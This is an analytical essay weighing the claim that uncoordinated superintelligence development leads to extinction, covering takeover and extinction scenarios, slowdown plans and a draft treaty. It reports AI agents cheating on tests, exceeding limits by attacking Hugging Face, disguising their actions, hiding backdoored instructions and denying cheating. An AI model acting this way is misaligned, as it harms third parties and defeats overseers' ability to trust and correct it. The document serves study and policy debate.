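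Cheating rates vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest of these rates can be a problem when people use agents on a large scale. If runs are independent, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of them has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs.

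A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and code. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

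Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the testing nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the incident over a total of six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Cotra judged it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents doing things their programmers had not intended (Defense One, 2026).

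The incident is strong evidence that training can produce agents that pursue a high score well beyond the limits their developers meant to set. It is weaker evidence that AI systems seek power, because the attack was a way to score well on the test. But one kind of misbehavior may lead to others. InternetUA also describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

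MIRI also argues, without relying on any incident, that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be bad for people, so building one is like entering a lottery in which most tickets lose. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered arguments of this kind in a 2024 essay, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They point out that most of the ways a neural network could fit its training data would fail on new data. Simply counting the possibilities would therefore lead us to expect that trained networks almost never work on new data, yet they usually do. Training heavily favours some outcomes over others, so the number of bad goals is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

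Their reply removes one reason to expect bad goals but gives no reason to expect good ones. Researchers have to look at what training produces to find out which goals it favours, and the evidence so far is mixed. The methods that led to the July incident also produced, a few months later, a model that cheated in fewer than one in a hundred of Gray Swan's runs.

### Developers cannot find and mend every flaw in time

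Developers would not need perfect control over an AI's goals if they could correct their mistakes as they went along. They do this now by releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and training the next one to do better. MIRI objects that this method works only if people survive the mistakes, and the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone.

MIRI gives several reasons why practice on weaker systems might not be enough. Some flaws may appear only in a system clever enough to act on them. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if people change the goal or switch the system off. A system that expected people to correct it could behave well until they no longer could. A test in which an AI has no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had one.

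Some of this behaviour has already appeared in weaker systems. MIRI cites the "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during later tests and tried, not very competently, to work out when it should lie. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Developers can try to train such behaviour away, but MIRI warns that a system penalised for dangerous thoughts may learn to hide them.

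The word "every" in this premise makes a large difference. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, any of which would be fatal, and developers have a 95% chance of catching each one. Their chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If there were only one such flaw, they would succeed 95% of the time. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and many flaws in a real system would be harmless or would become apparent early.

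People who expect alignment to improve with experience usually also expect AI to improve gradually. Each system would be only a little stronger than the one before, so lessons from one would mostly carry over to the next, and trusted older systems could help check newer ones. Ord's account suggests that gradual progress would be somewhat safer, because people could stay involved, give feedback when something went wrong and monitor what happened inside the systems. The July incident partly supports this view. The agents misbehaved long before they were strong enough to take over, and OpenAI gave investigators over a thousand full transcripts to learn from.

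People can fix AI's dangerous flaws in time only if there is a period when AI is capable enough to reveal them but still weak enough for people to correct. That period must also last long enough for them to do so. A race shortens it, as would AI that sped up its own development. It might disappear if systems learned to hide their flaws before anyone noticed them. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents were already breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

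Irving thinks humanity's survival depends on what AI can do, what motivates it and how people act, and believes that the most fundamental disputes about AI will not be settled until it is too late to change course. One explanation comes from MIRI's argument about testing. The most useful evidence would be the behaviour of an AI that really could take over, and nobody can collect that evidence safely.

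The two nevertheless draw different probabilities from this uncertainty. Irving puts the chance of a bad outcome at about 50%. MIRI warns against treating ignorance as even odds, because a lottery ticket will either win or lose but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. The warning is correct, but it doesn't show that the chance of a bad outcome is above 50%.

### A superintelligence could overpower humanity

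MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, each doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that new technology would not arrive 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects a superintelligence to save time by planning experiments very carefully, as designers of space probes do, and by working with very small machines that it could build and test quickly.

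Irving's argument needs less speculation about future technology. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the October essay, Irving thinks an AI could kill everyone with four kinds of skill:

- hacking, so that it could take over computer systems and move between them
- persuasion, so that people would act on its behalf
- concealing its thoughts from humans
- planning and coordination between many agents

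Irving adds that these skills are very close to ones AI companies deliberately train for. The agents in the July incident hacked, coordinated and, as Defense One reports, disguised what they were doing. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention a similar incident in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people. So by the summer of 2026, AI agents had shown all four skills in some form, though at a level far below what a takeover would need.

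Critics of this premise doubt that intelligence can be turned into power so easily. Armies, power stations and factories are physical, and people run them. If progress is gradual, there may also be many AI systems of similar strength with different goals. None could be sure of winning, so each might do better to bargain with people and the other systems than to fight. That would protect people only while they had something to offer or the systems stayed divided. The message board at OpenAI is a discouraging sign, since more than a thousand agents used it to work together though nobody had told them to.

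MIRI replies that a superintelligence would not start a fight it might lose. It would make itself indispensable, or stay hidden, until it could win. It could also prepare many plans at once and would need only one to work.

### Its aims would leave no room for human survival

Since disempowerment can leave people alive, the conditional claim also needs a reason why the survivors of a takeover would die.

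MIRI gives three reasons a superintelligence might kill everyone. It could divert the air, water, sunlight and land that people need to other uses. It would have a motive to get rid of people, because they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it. And it could build factories so fast that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months, even if it had no interest in people. Soares emphasises this last possibility on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that AI systems would rearrange the world for their own odd purposes "and we die as a side effect".

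Economists might answer with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can both benefit from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI replies that the law assumes the stronger party cannot gain more by taking what the weaker one has. Once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and sent many of the surplus horses to be made into glue. After that, the survival of horses depended on how fond people were of them.

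### How hard it is to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a team that studied how physically difficult it would be for an AI to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he explains that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They tested this hypothesis against three dangers.

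The first was nuclear war. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 3,000 survivors out of about 8.2 billion people, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every 2.7 million. The team still thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves.

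Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people.

The team's hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons but not for the other two dangers. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it.

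Irving's list of skills also includes persuasion and concealment, but not control of physical systems or independence from human workers. An AI might get that control by hacking the systems or hiring people. Independence would probably take longer, because an AI that killed power station workers too early would lose its own electricity supply.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply published by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods humans already know. MIRI makes the same point with chess. A person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

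A superintelligence might cause extinction by a method that no one has listed. This is a reasonable warning about any list of dangers, but it makes the premise difficult to test, because no study of known methods could count against it. The comparison with chess is also limited, because a chess player only has to trap one king, while any method of causing extinction, however unfamiliar, would have to reach every isolated group of people on Earth.

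The Observatory argues more convincingly that an AI could take control first and kill the survivors later, by any method and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in order to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that already ruled and had centuries to find them.

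One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows this order. In the passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases biological weapons, and drones then hunt down the few people left in bunkers and submarines. Pinker presents this as an example of a doomsday story he finds hard to take seriously. Still, it meets two of Vermeer's conditions, since the AI no longer needs human workers and can reach isolated survivors.

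Vermeer's condition that the AI must aim at extinction fits MIRI's argument less well. In two of his scenarios the AI uses weapons, and in the third it secretly makes gases to kill people. MIRI's third reason does not involve an intent to kill. An AI that built factories without caring about the climate could heat the planet as badly as one that meant to heat it. But this could happen only once the AI was already too powerful for people to stop.

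### How many people a takeover would kill

If an AI that had taken control could kill everyone whenever it chose, human survival would depend on whether it had any reason to keep people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, tries to estimate how many people would die if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

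Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that if the AI systems had no reason at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month, and Greenblatt estimates that it would reduce the resources they eventually control by well under a billionth. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough to prevent extinction.

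He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have such a preference. It might be left over from training, or they might expect a reward from others who cared about humans, such as an alien civilisation they met later. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight preference would not be enough, for instance because the systems were impatient or were racing one another to expand. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. The odds improve further because the systems might care more strongly or might not want to expand quickly.

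He considers two other causes of death as well. Adding the three together gives his overall estimate.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys the conditions people need to live | 15% |
| AI systems actively want people dead, or want to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% |
| AI systems kill people in order to take power or keep it | 5% |
| All causes, rounded | 25% |

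Greenblatt expects extinction in 25% of cases and, in the other 75%, the deaths of about 35% of people on average. The expected share of humanity killed is then about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). The survivors might not live well either, since an AI that cared only slightly about them could still keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

If extinction follows a takeover only 25% of the time, even a certain takeover would give just a 25% chance of extinction. Someone who accepted all of MIRI's other premises, and thought that failed coordination guaranteed a takeover, would still have to reject the conditional claim as worded. They could say instead that about half of humanity would die and the rest would permanently lose control of their future. Greenblatt thinks that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% should probably not change what people do, since a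 takeover would be terrible either way.

His estimate depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter put the chance of an AI caring even a little about human survival at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter argued that making an AI care about actual people in a way that kept them alive and well would take a good deal of successful alignment, and that developers who managed this would probably have prevented the takeover too. If alignment partly failed, the AI might care about something that only resembled people, such as crude simulations of humans who praised its work all day.

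The commenter's argument is strongest if an AI learns either what its developers intended or something unrelated. However, training might also produce a mix of goals, including some concern for people that is too weak to prevent a takeover but strong enough to make the AI spare the survivors. If the commenter is right and Greenblatt's 85% should be 15% or less, extinction becomes the most likely result of a takeover, and the conditional claim no longer fails at this step.

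## How humanity might survive without an international agreement

The conditional claim holds only if the other ways of surviving have, taken together, less than an even chance of working. This is a demanding condition because there are several such ways. If five routes to survival were independent and each had only a 13% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 50.2% (1 − 0.87⁵). The actual routes are not independent, however, and routes that depend on the same piece of luck add little to the combined chance. For example, if alignment is very hard, a company that spends a few extra months on it will probably fail, and so will a country that spends a year.

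### Four futures

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favour the one in which states jointly build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work) and later use it to halt development. The other three are a US national project to reach superintelligence first, continued light regulation of companies, and mutual threats of sabotage.

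The paper rates each future on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threats of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

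Only the halt avoids a "high" rating, which is why Barnett and Scher consider the other three unacceptable. A national project would have to stay ahead, keep its secrets, avoid a war, align its systems and turn its lead into lasting dominance, all without anyone using the project to seize power at home. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper adds that even if the project beat every other country, the AI systems themselves would probably end up with the power. Light regulation does nothing about loss of control. It also lets companies release very capable models openly, which would help people make biological weapons, and those are easier to build than to defend against.

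The halt has drawbacks too. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be difficult to bring about, would delay AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy", since researchers would still have to use the halt to make AI safe, which might take decades.

The ratings are the two researchers' judgments and don't include probabilities. A danger can be unacceptable even at 10%, so someone could agree with every rating in the table and still expect humanity to survive without a halt. Each of the other futures also has defenders who are more optimistic about it than MIRI is.

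### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without anyone else's agreement. A few months might also allow more alignment research than one would expect, because the developer could use its own AI systems to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, accepts a version of this argument. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. But they would have to be aligned already, or they might sabotage the work.

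But nobody has much of a lead. Dario Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, explores what might happen if the leader tried anyway. It mainly recommends a slowdown agreed with China, but it also follows several less preferred courses, which Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?*. In one, the leading American company grudgingly pauses just before AI can fully automate AI research. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and development resumes.

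Kokotajlo gave three reasons why a few months would probably not be enough. First, a misaligned AI might hide its flaws, a possibility MIRI also raises. Second, methods may change several times between today's systems and superintelligence, and developers might have to stop and start again at more than one of those changes. Third, a safe system may take longer to build than an unsafe one.

The scenario's six authors worked on it for much of a year and still disagree widely about how this course would end. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 70%, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%. Given that spread, an outsider should be wary of anyone who is sure that a short lead would be useless, or that it would be enough.

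A government could make the lead last longer. The AI Futures Project argued in August 2026 that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and benefit when American methods leak. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and stops completely. China would catch up in nine months at full speed, but would need eighteen if it could manage only half that speed without American work to copy. The extra nine months would help, but eighteen months is still far less than the "many years" of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary to make the risk very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

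### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describes a different source of restraint. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and relies on rivals' incentive to attack a superintelligence project before it is finished, which Katzke and Futerman also describe. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expects such attacks has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

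This idea is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other, since each acts only to protect itself. It also suits the way companies build AI today. Barnett and Scher note that training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes a project easy for rivals to detect and damage.

That could change if developers found ways to train powerful systems with much less hardware. Security must also be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. Each government must then recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, and an attack made on a mistaken guess could start a war. MIRI also warns that countries that had given up on military advantage might still build advanced AI for economic reasons. Their rivals might tolerate this, and some of those systems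 could be capable enough to escape control.

*AI 2040* considers a case in which the United States sabotages China's AI programme, then slows its own and spends the time it gains on safety. Hamamoto reports that its authors have "complicated feelings" about this. Done well, it might gain more time than a single company could. But the risk of war is high, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage without slowing down.

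MIRI suggests that states could make deterrence more reliable by giving one another access for monitoring and by limiting the infrastructure for AI development, much as earlier treaties limited warships and nuclear missiles. But if those limits were binding on the leading developers, the states would have coordinated in the sense the conditional claim means. Sabotage is therefore a way to survive without an agreement only if the threat of it is enough to deter states without these measures.

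### Companies that slow themselves

The best-known plan for slowing down begins with a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons he had come to think AI companies should slow the improvement of their models. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

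His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
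3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

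In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the view that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He calls for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself without people, and pace development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

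Anthropic also acted on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It paused model launches and delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

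The next day, Lifland published estimates of what these steps would achieve. In the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on generous assumptions would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

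These gains are small compared with Amodei's target of a year or two. At 2 to 3 days each, it would take about 120 to 180 such training delays to gain one year. The longer waiting period might gain four months or a little more, but only if a government required it.

Amodei's supporters can answer that the steps are valuable as practice and as an example. Anthropic's "race to the top" is the idea that rivals will copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens and that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is still woefully inadequate, and that a company trying to lead a race to the top also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

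In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the matter to companies at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing might hope to be hired by the company they were checking, or lack the resources to challenge it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to restrain the energy company Enron.

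Amodei's plan is also only partly an alternative to international coordination, since its third step is coordination. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States alone could make the risk very small, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so explicitly.

### Ordinary regulation and resilience

All the routes so far assume that superintelligence would be an emergency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in medicine, because users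 want proof that a system is reliable.

If this is right, governments have time to deal with problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control very capable systems by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, even if nobody has solved alignment. They recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, because a failure or abuse of power by one of them would do more damage.

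The events of 2026 have weakened two of these premises. One is that slow adoption also limits how fast AI becomes dangerous. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator, and Amodei says the recent acceleration comes from this internal use. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate them last.

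The other is that organisations will keep AI systems away from anything important until the systems have proved reliable. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before anyone had judged them reliable enough for such power. Safeguards including monitoring and limits on access should have stopped them.

The premise that the rest of the economy will adopt AI slowly has held up better. Even Kokotajlo's complaint assumes that AI has not yet spread to most other jobs. In *AI 2040*, economic growth does not reach 50% a year until 2032, and Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, dismissed even that as close to "science fantasy". The Hugging Face attack also fits the resilience argument in one respect. Amodei notes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

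Slow adoption could matter a good deal for the risk of extinction in particular. If the world is slow to build robots and automate its power stations, AI will take longer to gain two of the things Vermeer considers necessary for extinction: control of physical systems and independence from human workers. But the delay helps only if people notice the danger and act in the meantime.

### Easy alignment, or a stall

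Humanity could also get lucky and survive a race. Current alignment methods work fairly well on current systems, and they might keep working. Competitors could then cut corners and still build superintelligence that did what they intended. But nobody has tried those methods on a system that could take over. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), expects alignment to get gradually worse as AI approaches superintelligence. More capable systems will act more independently, scheme more coherently and have more options that they never encountered in training.

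Kokotajlo thinks people could solve alignment given enough time, but he does not expect them to solve it soon enough. He told Rodriguez and Cox that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on us. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, a race would still risk dictatorship and war. Both would be disasters, but humanity would probably survive them, so they count against the claim that extinction is more likely than not without an agreement.

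Progress might also stall before AI becomes dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, includes a plateau among its scenarios for advanced AI, though it expects even existing systems to transform society. Kokotajlo says that predictions of deep learning "hitting a wall" have a terrible record, since within a couple of years AI has overcome every barrier anyone named. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn a skill. But that matters less for AI research, where computers can generate large amounts of data.

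There is better evidence for slower AI progress than for a stall. When the AI Futures Project checked its *AI 2027* scenario against events, it found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario assumed. A provisional update with data up to July 2026 put the figure at about 75%. At that rate, what the scenario expects within three years would take four. The extra year is about as much as Amodei hopes to gain by pacing, but it makes people safer only if they use the time well.

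### The risk with and without coordination

Forecasters rarely estimate the risk both with and without an agreement. In an October 2025 post, Greenblatt laid out scenarios that make such a comparison possible, sorted by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. Plan A requires enough will for a strong international agreement and a long slowdown. In Plan B, the US government takes the danger seriously but has no such agreement, so it can slow down only as far as the country's lead allows. In Plan C, the government does little, and the leading company uses its own lead to slow down. In Plan D, even the company is unwilling to slow down much, and safety depends on a small group of concerned employees with limited resources.

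*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters for a similar range of plans, though its Plan B relies on sabotage. Lifland estimated how each would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his medians, as Hamamoto reports them, but shows the chance of a takeover rather than the chance of avoiding one. The second column shows the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each course is.

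| Course | Time for the transition | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of this course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation, no sabotage | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
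| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

The plans differ most visibly in time, but they must differ in other ways too. A company that uses up part of its lead gains only about five weeks over a full-speed race, yet Lifland estimates that its takeover risk is 15 percentage points lower. Presumably a company willing to give up five weeks would also be more careful in other ways. The amount of safety work differs even more than the time. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years in a full-speed race and a million under the international slowdown, 5,000 times as much.

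Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and his co-authors' estimates of the chance of takeover in a full-speed race range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). None of the authors considers an agreement safe. They put the chance of takeover under the international slowdown at 19 to 30%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even then, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

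In Lifland's table, every course without an agreement has at least an even chance of ending in takeover. Weighting the four courses by the middle of each range in the last column gives an average of about 65%. But the conditional claim is about extinction, and a 65% chance of takeover would make extinction more likely than not only if a takeover would kill everyone at least 77% of the time. MIRI thinks it would. Greenblatt's estimate is 25%, which would make the chance of extinction about 16% without an agreement and 7% with one. On those figures, an agreement would more than halve the risk of extinction, but extinction would be unlikely either way.

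## What an agreement would have to do to prevent extinction

A halt does not by itself make superintelligence safe, but it gives researchers time to solve alignment. It prevents extinction only if it lasts until they succeed, or if it is permanent. A public statement of October 2025 accordingly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to Scher and colleagues. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

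Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending a halt:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

Governments might add their own conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Meeting all the conditions could take decades. The group thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

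The halt therefore has to last until researchers solve alignment. Suppose they have a 5% chance each year of solving it, and the halt has a 5% chance each year of collapsing. The solution then comes first only about half the time. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, the solution comes first about five times in six. If alignment is impossible, the halt has to be permanent, and even with a 1% yearly chance of collapse, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

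### The draft treaty

In November 2025 Scher's group published a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, whose numbers it describes as best guesses. The United States and China would lead and would at first be the only members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the treaty from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would have a reason to join because members would sell AI chips only to one another. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

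The draft agreement limits computing power because nobody can reliably predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations, and hardware in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia AI chip. The table shows how long sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take to reach each limit.

| Training | Time on 16 H100s | Rule |
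|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Up to a week | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A week to two years | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | More than two years | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | More than ten weeks | Banned |

For training in the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before the training began.

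These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by then 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The drafters set the limits below the level they considered dangerous, to leave room for error and for better algorithms.

Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared site. The owners would keep their chips. The drafters think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track, because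 the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce them.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Cameras and measurements of power use would provide further evidence, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

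The drafters would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Banning methods for training AI across many small sites would make inspections harder to evade. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But approval would require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by giving them everything the technical body learns.

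A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" under the draft, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These could also target countries that had never joined. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it began work on superintelligence.

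The plan works best if states adopt it before anyone has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The numbers that make up a top open model occupy about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. An agreement made after such a model exists would have to police the use of AI as well as its training, down to very small clusters.

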